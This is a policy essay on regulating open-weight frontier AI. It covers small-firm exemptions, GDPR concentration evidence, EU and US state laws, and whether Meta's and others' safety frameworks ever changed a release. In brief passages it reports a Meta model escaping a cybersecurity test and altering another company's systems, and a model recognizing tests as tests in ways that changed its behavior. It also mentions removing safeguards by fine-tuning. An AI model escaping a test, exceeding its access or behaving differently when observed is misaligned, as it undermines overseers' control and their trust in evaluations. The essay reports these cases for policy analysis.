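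Exempting small firms also creates risk, because a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue. Moonshot was a start-up when it released Kimi K3. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that cutoffs based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage start-ups. It cites as a precedent American workplace-safety rules that partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records. Exempting a ten-person workshop from record-keeping puts few people at risk, but exempting an AI laboratory may endanger many more.

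Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a cheap screening test for every model and a full assessment only for those whose scores suggest they could be dangerous. If screening cost $200,000, the firm earning $200 million would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue unless its model needed the full assessment. Governments could also run the expensive tests themselves, as the British and American institutes already have for some open models.

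### What a privacy law did to competition

The best evidence that rules can concentrate a market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which regulators began enforcing on May 25, 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, as if from France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

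One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers, and they had mostly kept the big ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market with many small firms. The total rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171. In advertising alone it rose 25 percent. When they left out Google and Facebook, concentration fell 6.2 percent, so those two companies were responsible for the increase.

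By the end of 2018, overall concentration was back where it had started, but advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. The researchers put more weight on the one-week results because the number of suppliers per site had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group for the longer period. Regulators issued few fines that year, which might be one reason sites went back to using more suppliers. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), has the same headline figures.

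The study supports the defenders' warning, but it did not measure the cost of compliance. Small suppliers lost business when websites dropped them, probably in part because the websites thought well-known partners carried less legal risk. An AI law could have the same effect if it made customers answerable for the models they use. A hospital, for example, might choose a Google model over a start-up's. Exempting the start-up could make matters worse by making its model look less safe. New York's law mostly avoids this problem. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it does not count companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models as frontier developers.

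The comparison is also imperfect because the GDPR applies to companies of nearly every size, while the new AI laws apply to a handful. Facebook, now Meta, was one of the two companies that gained.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews later studies of the GDPR, finds modest effects. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent. Firms stored 26 percent less data, but this raised their production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The review considers the most reliable finding to be that small firms bore the cost while large ones benefited from market concentration. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's data protection law allows.

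### Duties that open developers cannot meet

Lawmakers can't solve the control problem in the same way, because a large open-weight developer has it too.

| Duty | Can a closed developer do it? | Can an open-weight developer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the results and the reasons for release | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold a model that crosses a threshold | Yes | Yes, before the weights are public |
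| Watch for misuse and close accounts | Yes | Only on its own hosted service |
| Correct or withdraw a model after release | Yes | No |

A law that required the last two of every developer would end open release for the models it covered. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, raised a similar objection to the original New York bill. It argued that open-source developers "cannot possibly foresee and prevent every potential misuse of their models" and that the bill would have held them to a vague standard of "unreasonable risk".

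This is a good argument against those duties, but it doesn't apply to the first three, which are the ones critics of light frameworks mostly want. The European Union's Code of Practice already makes this distinction. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code accepts that misuse of open models is hard to monitor after release, so it instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

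A rule that both open and closed developers can obey may still be harder on open ones. If a law limits how much a model may help attackers, a closed developer can comply by filtering requests, while an open-weight developer would have to remove the ability from the model or withhold the weights. Defenders of light frameworks see this as a bias against openness. Critics can reply that filters prevent some harm, so a developer that gives them up has chosen a more dangerous way to release the same model.

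The critics are right to the extent that filters work. If attackers can easily get past a hosted model's filters, the closed developer should fail the test too. A fair rule would therefore require testers to attack the closed model's filters as hard as they attack the open model's resistance to retraining. The jailbreaks that Far.ai found suggest some closed models would do badly.

### How current law treats open-weight developers

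Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation, but it exempts genuinely open-source models from part of this requirement. The exemption ends when a model carries "systemic risk" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that category currently means models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks whatever the license. Because the cutoff depends on the amount of computation used in training, a start-up that trains a model above it gets no relief for being small.

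*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) links the model's release to the exemption, but the connection is doubtful. The license restricts resale, so the model may not count as open source, and its size may well put it above the computing cutoff. Muse Glimmer, which is small and freely licensed, is more likely to benefit.

Developers of models with systemic risk can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice, and regulators then presume that they meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, suggested that the European approach was flawed. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Mistral, a much smaller open-weight developer, reportedly committed to the Code. If the cost of compliance were the main obstacle, Mistral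 would have had more reason to refuse than Meta.

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither the California law nor the New York law applies to small developers, and that New York's also excludes academic research at accredited universities. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies, including Meta.

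| State | What large developers must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Publish a safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Publish a framework and pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law originally applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It now uses a revenue test, which spares the kind of company that defenders worry about, a start-up that has raised a lot of money but has few customers. Illinois also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to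 Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so a conglomerate can't avoid the law by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

Frontier developers below the revenue cutoff still have some duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report with each model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on it. An open-weight developer can do this as easily as a closed one.

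Companies that modify other people's models may face more difficulty in future. California and New York count the computing used for later modifications toward the 10^26 total, so a company that heavily retrains a large open model could be unsure of its legal status. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that direct duties on such companies could keep small ones out of the market and increase concentration. This is a strong version of the entrenchment argument, because many of those who benefit from open weights are small firms adapting someone else's model. It supports putting the duties on the original developer.

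### The exclusion from the American review

The federal government has gone further than the states by leaving open-weight models out of its review. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On August 4, the White House told the leading companies how the review would work. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on American press accounts, said that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would be reviewed. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open models would also be exempt.

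Submission is voluntary, and the government has said little about the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the rules were still unpublished, so these accounts rely on people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supports the exclusion, saying that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Other supporters say a review would be pointless because users can strip out whatever safeguards it approves. They add that the government couldn't enforce a negative verdict, since copies spread around the world within minutes and only law-abiding Americans would obey a ban. Another argument is that if American open models had to wait for a review and Chinese ones did not, customers could choose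 the Chinese ones.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that they should still be tested. He cites Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no sense in testing that version less just because anyone will be able to download it.

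On removable safeguards, he answers that people can also strip them from closed models, by fine-tuning the model or training a copy on its answers. That is true but doesn't show that reviewing an open model would achieve anything. A better answer is that reviewers can test the model with its refusals already removed, which would help the developer decide whether to publish the model.

On enforcement, MacCarthy argues that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push a dangerous model onto obscure sites that ordinary companies would avoid. This would reduce casual misuse, but a determined criminal needs only one copy. Enforcement is much easier before release, when a single American company has the only copy. For Chinese models, he recommends requiring compliance for access to the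 American market and negotiating with Beijing.

The best remaining argument for excluding open models from review is that they are less capable than the closed models under review. Xinhua reports that open models could be reviewed later if they make a breakthrough. But an open model can trail closed ones and still give most attackers new capabilities, as GLM-5.3 appears to have done. If review began only after an open model had caught up, its weights would already be public.

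### Whether the argument fits Meta

A cost of $10 million a year would be about 0.004 percent of Meta's advertising revenue. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, could also absorb it easily. So neither company can cite the fixed-cost problem in its own defense.

Meta has already accepted some of these costs. In September it signed the White House's voluntary AI accord, which Nvidia also signed, and in December the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

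The control problem affects Meta as much as a start-up, but the consequences are less serious for Meta, which runs its own hosted services and keeps its most advanced model closed. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, says Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta can therefore withhold a dangerous model's weights and still earn money from the model, while a start-up that attracts customers by publishing weights might lose its main product.

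Defenders of Meta can still argue that a rule binding Meta would indirectly hurt small companies, which need Meta's weights because they can't afford to train their own models. That is plausible, but the harm would depend on how many releases the rule stopped. If Meta withheld one model in ten, small companies would still have the other nine, as well as other developers' open models.

### Whether closed companies have gained

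Closed companies have an interest in rules that remove cheap open competitors, but so far they have gained little. The August review makes demands of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not of their open-weight rivals. The Straits Times called it a setback for Amodei.

The Illinois law is another test of whether large AI companies accept regulation in order to burden start-ups. The technology industry lobbied hard against the law, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Both companies earn far more than $500 million, so they will have to pay for the annual audits. Small rivals will not, so the law is a poor way to burden start-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI may still benefit from looking responsible, or from a mild state law that makes a harsher one less likely.

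Closed companies are also asking Congress for protection from antitrust law, which would benefit them by letting them cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that use the protection to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. The proposal comes from supporters of open competition, and it requires outside testing before release, which Meta's framework doesn't.

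### A company's own rules and the law

The entrenchment argument concerns rules that bind every developer, but a company's own safety framework binds only that company. If Meta promised to withhold any model that crossed a fixed threshold, the promise would cost start-ups nothing, and rivals might gain customers. Using the entrenchment argument to defend Meta's own light framework therefore shifts the discussion from that framework to industry-wide rules.

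A defender could argue that lawmakers copy voluntary promises and impose them on everyone. This has some basis, since the new laws grew out of frameworks that companies had already published. But the state laws include a revenue cutoff, so a strict promise by Meta need not become a strict duty for a small firm.

Fixed costs partly justify a lighter framework for a start-up. A company with forty employees can reasonably promise fewer tests than Meta, but it can't use fixed costs to justify high thresholds or wide discretion, because a clear rule takes no more work to write than a vague one. A rule such as "We will not publish a model that scores above 75 percent on this test" may even be easier to apply, since nobody has to argue about what it means.

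The entrenchment argument is a relevant and sometimes correct objection to a legal duty. It is a good reason to reject uniform rules and rules that require developers to control weights that are already public, but a weak reason to reject a pre-release testing requirement that applies only to the largest companies or the most capable models.

The state laws have created a different incentive for light frameworks. Under California's law, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The Illinois audits will also check companies against their own standards. A company that promises more therefore runs a greater risk of being found in violation. Meta's advertising business earns $1 million in under three minutes, so the fine itself would matter little to the company, but a public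 finding that it broke its word could be more damaging. Lawmakers could remove the incentive by setting minimum contents for every large developer's framework, including at least one fixed condition for withholding a model. The existing cutoffs would exempt small firms.

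## Has a framework ever changed a release?

Critics say that a light framework would not change any release its developer wants to make. The most direct reply would be a case in which a company wanted to publish a model but, because of its framework, delayed the release, altered the model or withheld the weights. A defender with a good example could answer the critics without arguing for the value of openness.

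### What would count

In a convincing example, the developer delayed, altered or withheld a release and cited a reason stated in its framework, such as a test score or a risk rating. Outsiders must also be able to check the evidence, either because the developer published its results or because someone independent repeated the tests.

A framework could also work without leaving a public trace. A team that knows the rules might drop a dangerous subject from a model's training months before the company announces the model. A lack of public examples is therefore only modest evidence for the critics. But companies gain from describing a delay as caution, and outsiders can't easily tell a delay for safety from one for unfinished software. So it is worth asking of each decision whether the company would have made it anyway for commercial reasons.

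| Model | What the developer did | Reason it gave | Commercial or political reason to do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Postponed it in July 2025, released it in August | More safety tests | Its income comes from closed models, so waiting cost little |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Kept it closed in April 2026 | Hoped to open later versions | Needed a return on its AI spending |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 | The model's skill at hacking | American threats of sanctions |
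| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Published the weights on October 15, 2026 | The model met the framework's thresholds | Competition from Chinese open models |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | Kept it closed, as of October 2026 | Security and performance | Keeping its best model from rivals |

### OpenAI's postponement

OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Özcan and colleagues recount that when it announced plans for a new one in 2025, it said it would test the model against its Preparedness Framework. In July it postponed the release, citing safety concerns. It released the gpt-oss models in August, along with the worst-case study.

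OpenAI's release is the closest any open-weight release comes to a counterexample. OpenAI named the framework in advance, the delay was public, and outsiders can read the study and test the model. The framework may have changed the release date and the amount of testing. But the study found the model below the High threshold, so nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with a worse result.

Özcan and colleagues thought the delay might set a precedent, but stressed that it relied on a voluntary, internal process without outside oversight. In a later opinion article for Transformer, the same three writers reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

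### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, in its own assistant, with a private preview for selected partners. Kahn (2026) observed in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that this limited access made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

Meta's framework gave it a strong reason not to publish Muse Spark's weights. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model without safeguards met the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because testers could not rule out that it would materially help someone carry out one of the framework's threat scenarios. Meta then added refusals on dangerous subjects, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behavior over long periods. Of these safeguards, only the refusals would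 have come with a downloaded copy.

However, Meta did not give this as its reason for keeping the model closed. Its report assesses the model only as part of Meta AI, the hosted assistant. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* suggests that Meta's enormous spending on AI has to start paying for itself. Business Standard attributes the move away from open release to the poor reception of Llama 4. Either reason would have led Meta to the same decision.

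The framework may have changed the closed release, though. Meta says it built the safeguards in response to the High rating, and it published the test results. This case meets all three parts of a counterexample, but nobody could download the model. It is also hard to know how much the rating changed, since large hosted assistants generally have refusals and monitoring anyway.

The cyber tests are an example of a framework allowing a release. Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of 40 hacking exercises when it had one attempt at each. With ten attempts at each, it would probably have exceeded Meta's 75 percent trigger in at least one category. On a harder benchmark of multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the ten scenarios, and Meta rated its cyber risk moderate or lower.

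### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, which it said was unusually good at hacking. The company had no published framework as of June 2026, so this isn't evidence that a framework changed a release, though it does show that a company without one may still wait when its model is that good at hacking.

The delay changed little about what attackers eventually received, because Z.ai then published the weights. At most, the vetted partners who tested the model early gained two weeks to prepare. The episode is better evidence that a short staged release is practical, even for a company that attracts customers by giving its models away.

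### Muse Wonder and a rule about rank

Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed under Alexandr Wang's general rule against opening the company's most advanced technology. Meta has published no performance data for the model, according to Kitson, so outsiders cannot tell whether it crossed any threshold.

Wang's rule also depends on a model's rank among Meta's models. Once Meta builds a more advanced model than Muse Wonder, the rule will give no reason to keep Muse Wonder closed, though the model will be just as dangerous as before. A safety threshold, by contrast, can keep an old model closed and allow the release of a new one. Selling access to the best model and opening the next best is also an ordinary business strategy, so this case is weak evidence for the framework.

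Zuckerberg claimed another example in September, when he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. This may well be true, but he was arguing against calls to slow AI development, and nobody outside Meta can check the claim without the planned release date or the test results that caused the delay.

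### What changed before Muse Spark Open

By October, Meta was willing to publish the weights of a model closely related to the one it had rated High in April. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release." Meta gave it additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks.

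An image file on Meta's announcement has "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights" in its name, which supports Lambert's guess that the model is version 1.2 of Muse Spark. If so, it is presumably at least as capable as the April model, and Meta has to explain how its risk fell to moderate without the monitoring that protects Meta AI. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Meta removed the dangerous knowledge, or trained the model so that users can't easily recover it.
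- Meta retrained the model as an attacker would and found that it added little to what other open models could already do.
- Meta counted refusals that users can remove.

The first two would be good reasons to publish, but the third would mean that the framework's promise to consider adversaries who retrain the model had no effect.

The preparedness report should settle this, but Meta published the weights first. On October 15 it put detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". In its announcement, Meta reported strong safeguards "across risk categories measured" and did not mention tests of modified versions, though it encouraged developers to tune the model further with Meta's software. Meta had already written long reports for the closed Muse Spark and for Muse Spark 1.1, and a shorter one for a version that runs several agents at once.

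Even the April report was slow to appear. Meta announced it on launch day, but the published document is dated April 28. The delay matters less for a hosted model than for an open-weight one.

The release also went ahead under a renamed document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Anyone checking Meta's claim has to find out which thresholds applied in October and whether they differ from the ones in April.

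Still, this is progress since Llama 4, whose weights Meta published in 2025 without any public assessment against its own framework, as Özcan and colleagues noted.

### Commitments that bind and still allow release

A framework can constrain a developer without ending open release. Five commitments would help, and developers have already tried parts of most of them.

| Commitment | Closest existing practice | What Meta had promised by August 2026 |
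|---|---|---|
| A baseline fixed by date | OpenAI compares help for novices with the tools of 2021 | A baseline without general-purpose AI for choosing which outcomes to cover, but no date |
| Tests of modified versions before release | OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and published the results | To "consider" users who retrain the model, with no pass mark |
| An outside tester with a published report | The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were due | Outside experts where Meta thinks them appropriate |
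| Staged release | Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3 | To consider offering a dangerous cyber model to defenders first |
| Approval by independent directors | Meta's own plan | A new power for its directors |

Meta already works with outside testers on its closed models. The security firm Irregular published *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and Apollo Research tested Muse Spark for scheming. Apollo reported that the model recognized tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta's follow-up found that this affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and Kahn reports that Meta judged it "not a blocking concern for release." An outside tester can therefore publish an unwelcome finding, but the finding doesn't bind the developer unless the developer has said in advance which results would stop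 a release.

Meta also staged a release, intentionally or not. It updated the closed Muse Spark in early August, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), and published the open weights in mid-October. That gap of about ten weeks would have been long enough for an outside laboratory to test the weights and publish its findings.

### The promise about directors

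Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta's independent directors would approve its release criteria. He also wants other companies to adopt similar structures, according to *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of his essay.

Two months later, Meta credited the release of Muse Spark Open to its framework's thresholds and did not mention the directors in its announcement. It is unclear whether the directors had approved any criteria by then. The White House accord's January deadline for a board review may speed up at least part of this process.

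Directors could refuse a release that the two executives wanted, so this would be an improvement. But they would still be judging by criteria that may be vague, using evidence that Meta's staff prepared. Zuckerberg also controls 61 percent of Meta's votes, according to Fortune, which published Kahn's report, so a director who blocked a release he wanted might lose their seat. Meta could make the promise checkable by publishing the criteria, and then publishing each vote before it releases the weights.

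### Tiers of openness

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed release with tiers. A developer could open a model only as far as it had shown to be safe. Government institutes would help set the thresholds and tests. The developer might have to write a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise safety claim to its evidence.

| Kind of model | Who gets access | Main weakness |
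|---|---|---|
| Most models | Anyone can download the weights | The tests may miss a danger |
| Above a danger threshold, but scientifically valuable | Verified researchers can download the weights | A single leaked copy makes the model public |
| Dangerous, but useful to study | Researchers use the model in a sandbox, a controlled system that doesn't expose the weights | They can't freely modify it or study its internals |
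| Too dangerous for any tier | The developer and perhaps a few others | Most of the world gets no access |

The closest precedents for verified downloads are in medicine, where dbGaP and UK Biobank give approved researchers access to sensitive genetic and health records. The comparison is limited because a leaked model can help anyone who finds it attack others, whereas a leaked health record harms the people it describes. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and it leaked within about a week.

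The proposal would force a developer to justify each step toward openness, and most existing models could stay open. But it depends on thresholds that nobody has agreed on. The paper acknowledges that international standards bodies are slow, that national institutes have different priorities, and that access systems need continuing investment. It also acknowledges that some future models may not be safe to open at any tier.

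### One clause, rewritten

Developers don't have to wait for international standards to make their own clauses firmer. Meta's framework lets it deploy a High model once it has validated safeguards "such that the residual risk at release is 'moderate or lower.'" For open-weight models, Meta could replace that with something like this, in which the numbers are invented:

> This rule covers any open-weight release that matches or beats Muse Spark's April 2026 score on any chemical or biological test in our published list. Before release, an outside laboratory we have named will retrain the model to remove its refusals and raise its scores. We will publish the weights only if, on every test, the retrained model scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model available on April 1, 2026. The laboratory will publish the scores at least 21 days before we publish the weights. Any change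 that loosens this rule will take effect 90 days after we announce it.

| Question | Meta's clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A High rating, which Meta assigns | A score that matches or beats Muse Spark's |
| What action follows? | Add safeguards until Meta judges the risk moderate or lower | Withhold the weights if the retrained model exceeds the limit |
| Who decides? | One or two Meta executives | The outside laboratory's scores |
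| What evidence must Meta show? | A report with no fixed date | Scores, 21 days before the weights |
| Can Meta change the text at will? | Yes, with an entry in a public log | A looser rule has to wait 90 days |

Meta's April report contains enough data for a rough trial. It compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the obstacles attackers face.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models | Limit | Result |
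|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 56.3 | Fails |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 59.3 | Passes |
| Carrying out the work | 92.0 | 92.0 | 95.0 | Passes |

These scores are for the ordinary model, and a retrained one might do better. If the weights Meta published in October had scored the same, the rewritten clause would have required Meta to reduce the model's chemical abilities before release or withhold the weights. The clause can stop a release, but it can also allow the release of a model that is dangerous in absolute terms, because an existing open model was already as good or better on two of the three tests.

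The trial also exposes a flaw in the draft. Scores of 66.7 and 53.3 percent are what a model would get for answering 10 and 8 of 15 questions correctly, so a difference of only two questions could explain the failure. Telling a 3-point gap from chance would take roughly 2,000 questions, while a 10-point gap would take a more realistic 200 or so. A good clause would state the number of questions as well as the limit.

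### Objections from defenders

Zuckerberg objects to fixed procedures. According to Reporter.gr, he called the government's voluntary 30-day review fairly long for such a fast-moving technology, and Khaleej Times quotes him as preferring close cooperation to "a rigid process and review timeline". A company that writes its own rule can choose when the review period starts, whereas a government review might well delay every company at the worst moment. Meta's customers could also use a hosted version during the 21 days.

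He also argues that the market already rewards care. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, because people won't use agents that ignore their instructions (post quoted by Asianet Newsable). This is a good reason to expect companies to build obedient models, but it doesn't help with misuse, since criminals also want models that follow instructions.

A more practical objection is that a fixed test goes out of date. Developers can train to it, and it can block a harmless model or miss a danger nobody anticipated. Publishing the questions would make training to the test easier, and in biology it could spread harmful information. A developer could reduce these problems by letting the laboratory keep its questions secret and replace them regularly. To restore some discretion, the developer could also let the independent directors grant exceptions, provided they published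 their reasons before the weights were released.

Outside testing also depends on a small number of firms that want the developers' business. Irregular introduced its evaluation of Muse Spark by saying it was happy to have started working with Meta. A laboratory that fails a client's model may lose the client, so a government institute would be a better tester where one is willing. If no qualified tester is available, a strict clause would delay releases for reasons unrelated to risk. A developer could set a time limit, after which it may publish its own results and release the model, though a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could then try to stall until the limit passes.

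The hardest objection is that a promise binds only the company that makes it. OpenAI's delay in 2025 did not stop DeepSeek and Alibaba from publishing similar models within weeks. A dated baseline puts a careful developer at a greater disadvantage, because rivals' later releases would not raise its limit. Meta could reasonably add a clause that updates the baseline once a year, using only models whose weights are already public. The annual limit would still stop Meta from making a large jump by itself.
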